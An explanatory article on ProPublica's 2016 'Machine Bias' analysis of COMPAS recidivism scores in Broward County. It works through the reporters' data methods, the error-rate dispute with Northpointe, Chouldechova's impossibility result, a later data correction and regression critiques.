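# ProPublica's 2016 "Machine Bias" report on COMPAS risk scores in Broward County

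## What was the COMPAS score, and how did the reporters obtain and test it?

*Machine Bias* (2016) is an investigation into racial bias in criminal risk scores by Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson, Surya Mattu and Lauren Kirchner of ProPublica, an American nonprofit newsroom. It examines COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. The reporters compared the scores of several thousand people in Broward County, Florida, with their later arrest records, and found that the score's errors differed for Black and white defendants. Among those not arrested again within two years, 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants had a medium or high score. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, disputed the analysis. Part of the long debate that followed is about how the reporters built their data and what they counted as a new crime.

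### The score and its use in Broward County

Tim Brennan, then a statistics professor at the University of Colorado, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections program in Michigan, founded Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), in 1989. It was renamed equivant in 2017. They wanted an instrument that covered the main theories of why people commit crimes, so COMPAS rates "criminogenic needs" such as substance abuse and social isolation as well as the risk of reoffending. According to Angwin and colleagues, the core product uses 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. Some are factual, such as whether a parent ever went to jail or how often the person got into fights at school, while others probe attitudes, for instance by asking whether the defendant thinks "A hungry person has a right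 to steal." None of the questions is about race, but Brennan told the reporters that it is difficult to leave out everything that can correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, without losing accuracy.

Northpointe treats the specific calculations that turn the answers into a score as proprietary and does not disclose them. The day before publication, it gave ProPublica the basics of its formula, which includes education and employment. Larson, ProPublica's data editor, had to work out the rest from the company's papers. In a podcast interview, Data Stories' *Machine Bias with Jeff Larson*, he said he was not entirely sure but guessed that the software sorts the answers into topics and feeds them, with age, gender and criminal history, into a logistic model. Such a model is a standard formula that turns weighted factors into the odds of an outcome.

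COMPAS gives decile scores from 1 to 10 and labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Each Broward defendant who went through a pretrial assessment received at least three scores, for the risk of recidivism (committing another crime), violence and failure to appear in court. A decile is a rank, not a probability, so a recidivism score of 6 does not mean a 60 percent chance of committing another crime.

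Broward turned to COMPAS because its jails were crowded. A court-appointed monitor had overseen them since 1994, after a lawsuit by inmates, and in 2008 the sheriff's office chose to buy risk scores instead of building another jail. The scores were meant to help judges identify defendants who could safely go home before trial. Unlike Wisconsin, the county did not use the scores in sentencing. The system cost about $22,000 a year.

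The most detailed account of how Broward County used COMPAS is *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* (Blomberg, Bales and colleagues, 2010), a study that Florida State University researchers prepared for the sheriff's office. It describes about sixteen staff members who interviewed people at the main jail for some twenty minutes each, in sessions that ran as late as 4 a.m. For release decisions, the staff used only some of the COMPAS scales, including criminal involvement, history of violence, substance abuse and residential instability. About half of the information came from official records. The results also guided supervision after release. The protocol recommended electronic monitoring for people with a combined score of 8 to 10, while those at 5 or below had to report in person every other month and phone in weekly.

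It is hard to tell how much a score affected a given defendant. Judge John Hurley, who handled most of the pretrial release hearings, told ProPublica that he had found the scores helpful when he was new but had not relied on them "in a couple years." The reporters found a slight correlation between higher scores and longer pretrial detention, but noted that poverty could explain it, since poorer people struggle to pay bond.

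Angwin and colleagues wrote that the county scored nearly everyone it arrested, apart from people charged with murder and other capital crimes. The Florida State researchers reported that fewer people were scored, at least in the early years. Staff did not assess people at the three satellite booking sites, people who refused the interview, people likely to post a very low bond, some women moved to the female jail, or people released from the booking desk with a notice to appear. The researchers counted 9,408 assessments in 2009, against 94,253 bookings between January 2009 and June 2010. If the practice was similar in 2013 and 2014, many people with minor cases had no score, and ProPublica's percentages do not describe everyone the police arrested.

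### What earlier studies had left untested

In 2014 Eric Holder, then U.S. Attorney General, warned that risk scores might be adding to unjust disparities in the courts, and asked the U.S. Sentencing Commission to study them. The commission did not, and ProPublica began its own study. In 2013 the researchers Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh had reviewed 19 risk instruments used in the United States and found that most had only one or two validation studies, often by the people who had developed the instruments. Desmarais told the reporters that she could find no substantial body of American research on whether the scores were racially biased.

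Brennan and two colleagues published a validation study of COMPAS in 2009. They used data on 2,328 people and reported an accuracy of 69 percent for white men and 67 percent for Black men. New York State, an early buyer, published an evaluation in 2012, more than a decade after its pilot began, but did not examine racial differences.

The Florida State study came closest to ProPublica's question because it examined the same use of COMPAS in the same county. The researchers took people whom the jail had booked in 2009 and released before trial, linked 5,575 of them to their COMPAS scores, and checked for new arrests over periods of one to twelve months. Among the 2,518 people in the twelve-month figures, 18.1 percent of those with low scores were arrested again, compared with 38.4 percent of those with medium scores and 61.0 percent of those with high scores. Within each band, the rates for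 white and Black defendants were similar: 18.8 and 18.2 percent in the low band, 38.7 and 38.9 percent in the medium band, and 58.5 and 62.7 percent in the high band. Blomberg and colleagues saw no significant racial differences in these rates and judged the instrument highly predictive of recidivism.

This and what ProPublica found six years later can both be true. The Florida State researchers counted how many people in each score band the police arrested again, while ProPublica counted how many of the people without a new arrest had received a bad score. The 2010 table by race gives percentages but no head counts for each band, so a reader cannot use it to calculate the kind of figure ProPublica reported.

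In the 2010 study, the rearrest rate rose fairly smoothly with the score, and was only slightly higher at 5 (31.0 percent within a year) than at 4 (27.5 percent). ProPublica drew its main line between those two scores. It grouped medium and high scores together as "higher risk" because Northpointe's guide for practitioners says both bands draw more interest from supervision agencies than low scores do. That is a defensible reading of the guide, but it puts defendants with similar rearrest rates into different groups.

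ProPublica based its method on a 2006 study by Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army. Whiteacre examined a competing tool, the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, using data on 532 men in a work-release program, and tabulated its errors by race. The tool had wrongly classified 42.7 percent of the African American men as high risk, compared with 27.7 percent of the white men. Whiteacre urged correctional agencies to tabulate the errors in their own scores the same way.

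### The records request and the matching

Before turning to courts, Angwin tested whether airlines show different prices to different people, she recalled in ProPublica's *How We Decided to Test Racial Bias in Algorithms*. Larson had also tried online stores, without success, because reporters cannot file public records requests with a shop, as they can with a sheriff's office. Angwin said in WNYC Studios' *Criminal Mind Calculator* that she chose Northpointe because she wanted a story of national scope and it was one of two commercial vendors with a national market. The team picked Broward because it is a large jurisdiction that used COMPAS for pretrial release, in a state with strong open-records laws. The county's public defenders told Angwin they had never heard of the scores.

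The county first asked for $11,000 to fill the request, then lowered the price to $1,000 after ProPublica brought in a lawyer. Larson told the podcast that joining the records then took about a year. He did not say how long the county took to hand over the files.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the reporters' method. The sheriff's office supplied scores for all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. The reporters dropped assessments from probation, parole and other later stages, which left 11,757 people with a score from before trial. The files contained no criminal histories, and the county told Larson it did not know how to provide them. So the team downloaded around 80,000 criminal records, running through April 1, 2016, from the county clerk's website. It added jail records from the sheriff and prison records from the Florida Department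 of Corrections to determine when people had been incarcerated. For race, it used the sheriff's classification.

The scores and the court records shared no identifier such as a booking number. County staff told Larson that they matched the two by name and date of birth, an answer that he said "sank my soul a little bit." ProPublica also matched records by first name, last name and date of birth, and described this as the Florida State study's technique. But ProPublica's rule was stricter, because the Florida State team had also accepted matches on first and last name alone, or on last name and date of birth.

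A misspelled name or wrong birth date can attach one person's arrests to another, or cause a new arrest to be missed. The reporters checked a random sample of 400 cases and found errors in 15, or 3.75 percent, with a margin of error of plus or minus 1.8 percentage points. Larson estimated that he had looked at some 2,000 cases and that Angwin and Kirchner had probably checked more. He said Northpointe later pointed out four errors in the data. This error rate is too low to produce the gap between 45 and 23 percent unless the bad matches were spread very unevenly by race. The methodology article gives only the overall error rate.

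### What counted as a new offense

The reporters followed Northpointe's definitions where they could. The company's 2009 study defined recidivism as a fingerprintable arrest that led to a charge and a filing. ProPublica took this to mean that the jail had booked the person for a new crime, committed later than the one that led to the COMPAS score. They took the two-year window from Northpointe's guide, which describes the score as a prediction of a new misdemeanor or felony within two years.

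To apply the rule, the reporters first had to identify the crime that led to each score. They looked for a case with an arrest or charge date within 30 days of the assessment and excluded people for whom they found none. They did not count traffic tickets, some municipal ordinance violations, arrests for missing a court hearing, or later charges for crimes that predated the assessment. Misdemeanors as minor as driving with an expired license did count. For violent offenses, they used the FBI's list: murder, manslaughter, forcible rape, robbery and aggravated assault.

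In what follows, "rearrested" means a jail booking of this kind within two years of the score, which is a record of what the police and the jail did. The *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS) Datasheet*, a later description of the published files for researchers, lists two gaps. The charges come from Broward County alone, so a person who committed a robbery in Miami counts as not rearrested. The two years also start on the day of the assessment, even if the person then sits in jail and has less opportunity to offend. On average, the people in ProPublica's data spent about 623 days free, less than two years.

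A larger difficulty is that police do not notice all crime, and may notice more of it in some neighborhoods than in others. Larson mentioned the history of over-policing in Black neighborhoods in the South. If officers in Broward missed more of the offenses committed by white defendants, some white reoffenders would be counted as "not rearrested". They probably had higher scores than people who had stopped offending, so they would raise the measured false positive rate for white defendants (the share of people not rearrested who had a higher-risk score). The true gap between the races would then be wider than the one ProPublica measured. Nobody can say how much wider, because there is no independent record of who committed crimes.

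### Why the sample sizes differ

ProPublica's figures rest on three different groups of people, which has confused many readers of the tables.

| Analysis | People | Condition for inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates by race | 7,214 | Two years of information about new arrests |
| Regression on the score | 6,172 | The same, plus details of the original criminal case |
| Survival model | 10,314 | Any length of follow-up to April 1, 2016 |

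Most of the drop from 11,757 people occurred because the court records stopped on April 1, 2016, so a person scored in, say, October 2014 could not have a full two years of follow-up. The regression, which tested whether Black and white defendants with similar records got similar scores, excluded about a thousand more people because it required data on whether the original charge was a felony or a misdemeanor. The corresponding analyses of the violence score covered fewer people, with 6,454 for the error rates and 4,020 for the regression.

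The survival model (a Cox proportional hazards model, which Northpointe had also used) compares how quickly people are rearrested, so it can include someone who was followed for only fifteen months. The reporters excluded time spent in jail or prison. The score did have predictive value in this model. People with high scores were 3.5 times as likely to be rearrested as people with low scores, compared with 5.6 times in Northpointe's own study. The COMPAS bands correctly ranked two randomly chosen defendants 63.6 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent in the company's study, and the result was almost identical for white and Black defendants.

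### The published data and their reuse

ProPublica put its work online as *Data and analysis for 'Machine Bias'*. The collection contains a Jupyter notebook, which combines the program code with its results, and a database of criminal histories, time in jail and prison, demographics and scores. Anyone could rerun the calculations, move the line between low and higher risk, or change the definition of a new offense. This openness let an outsider discover that the two-year file keeps too many rearrested people. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) traces the error to a cutoff date that the reporters applied only to people who were not rearrested.

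Outsiders could not check the formula. The county gave ProPublica the scores but not the answers to individual questions, so neither the reporters nor anyone after them could use these files to find out which questions drove the gap. The data also expose the people in them, who appear by name without having been asked for consent, in files that have not been updated since 2017.

Computer scientists immediately began using the data to test methods for making predictions fairer, because it contained real records of race, criminal history and outcome. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, by 2019 it had become perhaps the most widely used dataset in the field, and most users had not checked it for processing errors. In one typical paper, *Learning Fairness-aware Relational Structures* (2020), researchers trained a new model on the Broward records and treated the rearrest column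 as "ground truth". All the weaknesses of that column therefore affect the new model and any claim that it is fair.

In 2021 Michelle Bao and colleagues objected to using COMPAS data as a benchmark. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) summarizes their complaints as being that arrests are a poor stand-in for crime, no reliable ground truth exists to correct them, the race labels are doubtful, the other variables carry racial bias, and selection has skewed the sample. They also worried that technical exercises would be mistaken for advice on criminal justice. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the field's data, repeats a recommendation from the same year to stop using COMPAS to demonstrate new methods. *Beyond Incompatibility* still used COMPAS because it was improving on a method that others had demonstrated on that data, and the two methods had to be compared directly. This need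 for comparison makes a benchmark hard to retire, and in 2024 COMPAS was still one of the three most common datasets in fairness research.

That last count comes from *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), which raises a further doubt about the benchmark. The researchers trained models on different random resamples of the Broward data and found that the error rates for each racial group varied radically between models. When they combined many models into one, the gap in false positive rates shrank to between 1.8 and 3 percent, far below what much of the literature reports. Much of the unfairness measured and then "fixed" in earlier papers may therefore have been chance variation between single models. This finding does not apply to ProPublica's count, which used the scores that Northpointe's software gave defendants in 2013 and 2014, not scores from models that researchers trained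 themselves.

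## How much more often were Black defendants wrongly scored as higher risk?

ProPublica's best-known finding comes from a simple count. The reporters sorted 7,214 people by their COMPAS score and by whether they were rearrested, meaning booked into jail for a new offense within two years. Anyone with a score of 5 to 10 counted as higher risk. ProPublica published these counts for Black and white defendants:

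| | Scored low | Scored higher risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, not rearrested | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black, rearrested | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White, not rearrested | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White, rearrested | 461 | 505 | 966 |

Of the 1,795 Black defendants who were not rearrested, 805 had a higher-risk score, a false positive rate of 44.9 percent. Among white defendants who were not rearrested, the figure was 349 of 1,488, or 23.5 percent. The mistake was 1.9 times as common for Black defendants, a gap of 21 percentage points. Chance could plausibly move that gap by about three points in either direction, too little to explain it. If the rate for Black defendants had matched the white rate, about 421 of them would have had a higher-risk score instead of 805.

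Among people who were rearrested, white defendants were more likely than Black defendants to have been given a low score. COMPAS had scored 461 of the 966 white defendants as low risk, a false negative rate of 47.7 percent, compared with 532 of the 1,901 Black defendants, or 28.0 percent.

### The cut point and the violence score

A lower cutoff for "higher risk" puts more people in that category, which raises the false positive rate for every group. Northpointe argued in a 37-page critique that ProPublica had inflated the rate by counting medium scores as higher risk.

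The reporters also calculated error rates counting only high scores (8 to 10) as higher risk. The false positive rates fell to 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants, so raising the cutoff would leave fewer people in both groups wrongly labeled higher risk. In its technical response to the company, ProPublica called the disparity "starker" at this cutoff. The ratio grows from about two to one to about three to one, but the gap shrinks from 21 to 11 percentage points.

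The higher cutoff would also miss more of the people who go on to be rearrested. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found unequal error rates across the whole range of cutoffs. She also doubted that the higher cutoff suited the purpose of such scores. The estimates she cites put the cost of a false negative at 2.6 to more than 15 times that of a false positive. Anyone who accepts those estimates has reason to prefer a lower cutoff.

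COMPAS's separate score for violent crime shows the same pattern. Of the people not rearrested for a violent offense, 38.1 percent of Black defendants (1,043 of 2,735) and 18.5 percent of white defendants (380 of 2,059) had a medium or high violence score. Of those who were rearrested for a violent offense, 38.4 percent of Black defendants and 62.6 percent of white defendants had a low score.

The original article called the violence score "remarkably unreliable" because only 20 percent of the people it predicted would commit violent crimes did so. This is harsh, because it treats a medium score as a prediction of violence and only 11 percent of the whole group was rearrested for a violent offense. When an event is that rare, even a useful score produces many false alarms. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) calculates this effect for a violence score that multiplies the odds of rearrest by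 4.3 for the people it flags. If 17.3 percent of all defendants are rearrested for violence, 47 percent of those flagged will be, but if only 2 percent are, the figure drops to 8 percent. The same study recalculated the false positive rates for COMPAS's violence score, using a different definition and cut point from ProPublica's, and got 14.2 percent for Black defendants and 4.9 percent for white defendants. These rates are lower than ProPublica's, but the ratio is again close to three to one.

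### Northpointe's objection

Northpointe used the same counts but divided by the number of defendants with higher-risk scores. A judge knows a defendant's score but not whether the defendant will be rearrested, so the judge needs to know how often a higher-risk score turns out to be right. Of the 2,174 Black defendants with such a score, 805 (37 percent) were not rearrested, compared with 349 (41 percent) of the 854 white defendants. By this measure, a higher-risk score was wrong slightly less often for Black defendants. The positive predictive values, the shares who were rearrested, were 63 percent for Black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants.

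Northpointe considered these values close enough to equal, a property called predictive parity, and concluded that the score was unbiased. It dismissed the article's error rates as being of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency." A teaching guide, *COMPAS and the Fairness Wars*, lists a 2024 statement in which the company again explains why it considers the instrument fair.

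ProPublica and Northpointe both started with the same 805 Black and 349 white defendants in the table above. ProPublica divided these counts by the row totals, and Northpointe divided them by the column totals.

The row labels in ProPublica's table are easy to misread. The row "Labeled Higher Risk, But Didn't Re-Offend" gives 44.9 percent for African Americans and 23.5 percent for whites. These are shares of the defendants who did not reoffend, but many readers will take them as shares of those labeled higher risk. Among defendants labeled higher risk, 37 percent of Black defendants and 41 percent of white defendants did not reoffend. The row "Labeled Lower Risk, Yet Did Re-Offend" has the same problem. It gives 28.0 percent for African Americans and 47.7 percent for whites, as shares of the defendants who reoffended. Among defendants with low scores, 35 percent of Black defendants and 29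 percent of white defendants were rearrested. A reader who misreads the labels this way gets both the direction and the size of the racial differences wrong.

The labels are at least ambiguous, but ProPublica made a clear mistake in its July 2016 reply to Northpointe. It wrote that "349 of the 1,488 categorized as higher risk" were not arrested again. But 1,488 is the number of white defendants who were not rearrested, and only 854 white defendants were categorized as higher risk. ProPublica also wrote that "45 percent of black, higher risk defendants" were misclassified, but the correct figure for that group is 37 percent. Northpointe had accused ProPublica of mixing up these two kinds of error. ProPublica answered "Not so" and said that it had reported false positive rates. Its numbers were the correct false positive rates, but its wording described Northpointe's measure.

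ProPublica's technical response makes a related error. It reports likelihood ratios, which show how much a higher-risk score raises the odds of rearrest above a group's starting odds. The ratio was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. ProPublica took this to mean that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with a higher score. In its own counts, however, 59 percent of white defendants with higher scores were rearrested, compared with 63 percent of Black defendants with higher scores. A higher score raised white defendants' odds by a larger factor, but Black defendants' odds started higher and remained higher.

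### The defendant's point of view

ProPublica's better argument is that Northpointe had evaluated the score only from the perspective of the people who use it. A defendant who will not be arrested again cares about the chance of getting a higher-risk score anyway. In Broward County, that chance was 45 percent for Black defendants and 23 percent for white defendants. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, told the reporters that the system might be unbiased from the perspective of the sentencer, "but from the perspective of a criminal defendant it could be biased."

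The effect of the gap in false positive rates depends on what happens to people with higher scores. Chouldechova considered a simple rule under which everyone above the cut point gets a longer penalty than everyone below it. Among people who do not reoffend, the average penalty then differs between the groups by the extra penalty multiplied by the gap. If a higher-risk score meant 30 more days in jail, Black defendants who were not rearrested would spend about six more days in jail on average than their white counterparts. If a high score instead led to help, such as access to a treatment program, the gap could benefit Black defendants.

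ProPublica also compared the share of defendants scored as higher risk with the share who were rearrested. Among Black defendants, COMPAS scored 59 percent as higher risk, and 51 percent were rearrested. Among white defendants, the figures were 35 percent and 39 percent. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS overestimated the risk of Black defendants and underestimated that of white defendants. This argument is weaker than the one about false positives, because the share scored as higher risk depends on the cutoff score and the rearrest figures in the data were too high.

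### Why both sets of figures are right

"Both were right," *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a recent book, says of ProPublica and Northpointe. Chouldechova, of Carnegie Mellon University, showed why with an equation that links the measures used by the two sides. With PPV for positive predictive value, it reads:

false positive rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − false negative rate)

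The base rate is the share of a whole group that was rearrested. The equation follows from the definitions, so it holds for any score and any set of counts. One can see this by building up the number of false positives step by step:

1. Start with the people who were rearrested, and multiply by (1 − false negative rate). This gives the number who were correctly scored as higher risk.
2. Multiply by (1 − PPV) / PPV, the number of wrong higher-risk scores for each correct one. This gives the number of false positives.
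3. Divide by the number of people who were not rearrested. This gives the false positive rate.

The division in the last step puts the base rate into the equation, because the number of people rearrested divided by the number not rearrested equals base rate / (1 − base rate).

The three factors multiply to 0.448 for Black defendants (1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720) and 0.235 for white defendants (0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523). These products are ProPublica's false positive rates, calculated here partly from the predictive values that Northpointe used in its defense.

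The false positive rates would still differ greatly if a higher-risk score were equally reliable for both groups and COMPAS missed the same share of people who were rearrested. If each group had the positive predictive value (61 percent) and false negative rate (37 percent) for all 7,214 defendants, and only the base rates of rearrest differed, the false positive rates would be about 42 percent for Black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants.

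This illustration does not show that base rates caused 16 of the 21 points, because the result depends on the values held fixed. If Black defendants kept their own predictive value and false negative rate but had the white base rate, their false positive rate would fall by 17 points. If white defendants kept their own two values but had the Black base rate, their false positive rate would rise by 15 points. In practice, a change in the base rate would usually also change the predictive value and the false negative rate.

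The equation proves that a score cannot have equal predictive values, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates in two groups with different base rates, unless a higher-risk score is never wrong. Other researchers reached similar results at about the same time. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan studied calibration, which means that people with the same score are rearrested equally often whatever their group. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) restates their result as showing that no score can be calibrated within each group and also have equal error rates when base rates differ, unless it predicts perfectly. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) concludes that no method can satisfy all kinds of fairness at once except in trivial cases, and names differing base rates as a major complication.

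Still, the gap did not have to be 21 points. Using a different cut point for each group, for example, could equalize the error rates, but the predictive values would then differ. If both groups had the overall error rates, 67 percent of Black defendants with a higher-risk score would be rearrested, compared with 56 percent of white defendants. The same label would then mean different levels of risk, which Northpointe could fairly call biased. A compromise is possible, because Chouldechova found that even a small difference in predictive values allows a wide range of error rates. If the predictive values had to stay equal, COMPAS could bring the Black false positive rate down to the white one only by giving a low score to about 70 percent of the Black defendants who were rearrested, instead of 28 percent.

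Since the result applies to any score, other ways of predicting rearrest should produce similar gaps. Farič and Bratko (2025), in *Machine bias: new experiments with COMPAS data*, tested this by training simple models on ProPublica's records. A model that used six facts about each defendant, but not race, had false positive rates of 29.0 percent for Black defendants and 15.1 percent for white defendants. A decision tree that used only age and the number of prior offenses had rates of 35.2 and 20.1 percent. All their models were right about two-thirds of the time. Farič and Bratko suggest that COMPAS "may be wrongfully vilified" and that researchers should look for the cause in the data and in society. Their results show that the gap can arise without anything special in Northpointe's formula. The gap could still be harmful, because the new models were trained on the same arrest records and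 would repeat any bias in them.

The base rates also come from those records, so they measure arrests. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) object to treating them as facts about crime, and say they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate. Chouldechova raises a similar doubt about her own analysis, noting that police in the United States cleared only 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes in 2015. Her equation is not in dispute, but if the two groups in Broward actually reoffended at the same rate, it would allow both equal predictive values and equal error rates.

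### The 998 people who should not have been in the file

ProPublica's two-year file also overstates the base rates of rearrest. The economist Matias Barenstein found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that the reporters kept people in the file if they could observe them for two years or if they were rearrested within two years. The court records did not cover two full years for people scored after April 1, 2014, so the rule kept those people only if they were rearrested. This added 998 rearrested people to the file.

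Dropping them reduces the file from 7,214 people to 6,216 and the base rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. The results by race, rounded to whole percentages, change as follows:

| | Black, published | Black, corrected | White, published | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51 | 43 | 39 | 30 |
| Positive predictive value | 63 | 55 | 59 | 49 |
| False positive rate | 45 | 45 | 23 | 23 |
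| False negative rate | 28 | 28 | 48 | 49 |

Removing the 998 extra people cannot change the false positive rates, because those rates are calculated only from people who were not rearrested, and all 998 were rearrested. In Chouldechova's equation, the fall in the base rate and the fall in the predictive value cancel out. The false negative rates could have changed but hardly did, because 62 percent of the extra people were scored as higher risk, close to the 63 percent among the other people who were rearrested.

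ProPublica's main finding therefore holds after the correction, and so does the explanation from base rates, which still differ by about 13 points. Northpointe used the same faulty file for its critique, as did the academics who defended the score, and none of them noticed the error. The correction somewhat weakens Northpointe's case. In the corrected data, about half of the higher-risk scores are wrong (45 percent for Black defendants and 51 percent for white defendants), and the predictive values are six points apart instead of four. A higher-risk score is still right more often for Black defendants, which is the direction Northpointe would want.

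Barenstein's corrected data still omits the last 756 people in ProPublica's numbered list of defendants. He could not find out why ProPublica had left them out, but he did the same to keep the two files comparable. Including them could shift the false positive rates a little. Other researchers avoid the two-year cutoff altogether, as ProPublica did in its survival model. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025), for example, follows 8,690 of the defendants from their first release until they are rearrested, return to custody for another reason or reach the end of the records.

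The correction undoes one of ProPublica's arguments. In its July 2016 reply, ProPublica said that COMPAS underestimated white defendants' risk, because it scored 35 percent of them as higher risk while 39 percent were rearrested. In the corrected file, COMPAS scored 32 percent of white defendants as higher risk, and 30 percent were rearrested. It wrongly scored 349 white defendants as higher risk and 314 as low risk. The imbalance is far larger among Black defendants, with 805 wrongly scored as higher risk and 375 as low risk.

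## Does the gap remain when age and criminal record are taken into account?

The comparison of 45 and 23 percent covers Black and white defendants who were not rearrested, but it doesn't account for any other differences between them. If the Black defendants were younger or had longer records, almost any risk score would have rated them higher. ProPublica considered and rejected this explanation in its story, writing that a statistical test had "isolated the effect of race" from criminal history, later rearrest, age and gender. It reported that Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely to get a score predicting a new crime, and 77 percent more likely to get one predicting a violent crime. The last two figures come from a separate analysis, which is much easier to dispute than the simple count behind the first two.

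### What "45 percent more likely" means

The test was a logistic regression, which estimates how much each of several factors changes the odds of an outcome while the others stay fixed. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not.) The outcome was a higher-risk score, 5 or above. Besides race, ProPublica included sex, three age bands, the number of prior offenses, whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanor, and whether the person was rearrested within two years. For Black and white defendants, the model reads:

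log odds of a higher-risk score = −1.526 + 0.477 if Black + 1.308 if under 25 − 1.356 if over 45 + 0.221 if female + 0.269 for each prior offense − 0.311 if charged with a misdemeanor + 0.686 if rearrested

The 45 percent follows in three steps:

1. Take a white man between 25 and 45 with a felony charge and no prior offenses, who was not rearrested. Only the constant applies to him. His odds are e^−1.526, or 0.217, which is a probability of 17.9 percent.
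2. For a Black man who is otherwise the same, add 0.477. This multiplies the odds by e^0.477, or 1.61, and raises the probability to 25.9 percent.
3. Divide 25.9 by 17.9. The result is 1.45, or "45 percent more likely".

The figure is correct for that man, but ProPublica presented it as a fact about Black defendants in general. The same model gives other men with felony charges quite different figures:

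| Defendant | White: chance of a higher-risk score | Black: chance of a higher-risk score | Black defendant more likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 45, no priors, not rearrested | 5.3% | 8.3% | 56% |
| 25 to 45, no priors, not rearrested | 17.9% | 25.9% | 45% |
| Under 25, no priors, not rearrested | 44.6% | 56.4% | 27% |
| Under 25, three priors, rearrested | 78.2% | 85.2% | 9% |

The odds ratio is 1.61 in every row, with a plausible range of about 1.4 to 1.8 after allowing for chance. ProPublica would have been safer publishing this number, although few newspaper readers are used to odds.

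The 77 percent comes from a similar model of the violence score. In that model, the baseline man has a 9.6 percent chance of a medium or high score if he is white and a 17.0 percent chance if he is Black. Age matters more than race in both models. Being under 25 instead of 25 to 45 makes the baseline man 2.5 times as likely to get a higher-risk score and 7.4 times as likely to get a higher violence score.

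Northpointe called these "reverse" regressions and said that they were misspecified and that the risk ratios were miscalculated and misinterpreted. Validation studies normally predict rearrest from the score, because the score comes first. ProPublica replied that it was testing whether race was related to getting a higher score, other things being equal, and not trying to predict rearrest. That is a reasonable question, and economists study pay discrimination in much the same way, with pay as the outcome. But the regressions also control for later rearrest, which is odd because nobody could have known about it when the software calculated the score. ProPublica relied on this control when Northpointe accused it of ignoring base rates, saying that the regression had accounted for the difference in rearrest rates.

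### The opposite question

By another definition, used in professional standards for educational and psychological tests, a test is biased if the same score means different things for different groups. In September 2016, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp applied this definition to ProPublica's data in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They asked whether race helps to predict rearrest once the COMPAS score is known.

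Flores and colleagues kept the 5,278 Black and white defendants from the regression file and used the full score from 1 to 10. With only age, sex and race in the model, Black defendants had 1.45 times the odds of being rearrested. The match with ProPublica's 45 percent is a coincidence. When they added the score, the odds ratio for race fell to 1.09, which was not statistically significant. Each extra point on the score multiplied the odds of rearrest by 1.30, and this effect was practically the same for both races. The rearrest rates for white and Black defendants were 29 and 35 percent in the low band, 53 and 56 percent in the medium band, and 73 and 75 percent in the high band. These rates are all somewhat too high because the file includes too many rearrested people. Flores and colleagues concluded that a given score means roughly the same likelihood of rearrest for either race, and that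 they had found no evidence of racial bias.

Their result for violent crime is less clear. The odds ratio for race fell from 1.57 to 1.24 after they added the violence score to the model, and they reported the remaining difference as not significant. But their published fit statistics imply a p-value of about 0.02 for race, below the usual threshold of 0.05. Black defendants were also rearrested for violence more often than white defendants in every risk band, for example 47 against 38 percent in the high band. If this is bias, it runs against ProPublica's argument, because the score would be understating Black defendants' risk of violent rearrest relative to white defendants'.

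Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had tested the recidivism scales on the wrong population, because Northpointe had developed them for people on probation or parole. But Broward County was using the scores on people awaiting trial, so the objection is a better criticism of the county than of the reporters.

### How both results can hold

Suppose a score flags some defendants as risky. In both group A and group B, 60 percent of the people it flags are rearrested, as are 30 percent of those it doesn't flag. Group A has more young people with long records, so the score flags 60 in every 100 people in group A and 30 in every 100 in group B.

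| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, rearrested | 36 | 18 |
| Flagged, not rearrested | 24 | 12 |
| Not flagged, rearrested | 12 | 21 |
| Not flagged, not rearrested | 28 | 49 |

Flores and colleagues would find no bias in this example, because 60 percent of the people flagged in each group were rearrested. Yet among people who were not rearrested, the score had flagged 46 percent of group A (24 of 52) and 20 percent of group B (12 of 61). Among those who were rearrested, it had flagged 75 percent of group A and 46 percent of group B. Among both the rearrested and the not rearrested, the odds of being flagged were 3.5 times as high in group A as in group B, the same ratio as before taking rearrest into account.

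Controlling for rearrest does not remove the difference in this example because rearrest is a poor measure of how risky someone was. In the regression, a person with a 60 percent chance of rearrest looks the same as a person with a 30 percent chance if neither is rearrested. ProPublica's answer about base rates therefore fails. The difference would disappear only if the predictor were perfect or the two groups had the same mix of risks.

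The controls for age, prior offenses and charge are more useful, and they explain part of the gap. In Flores and colleagues' counts, 58 percent of Black defendants and 33 percent of white defendants had a higher-risk score, an odds ratio of about 2.7. ProPublica's controls reduced the ratio to 1.6. If the regression had included everything that COMPAS uses, the ratio would have fallen to about 1, because race is not one of the inputs. The remaining gap must come from inputs that ProPublica left out or measured too roughly.

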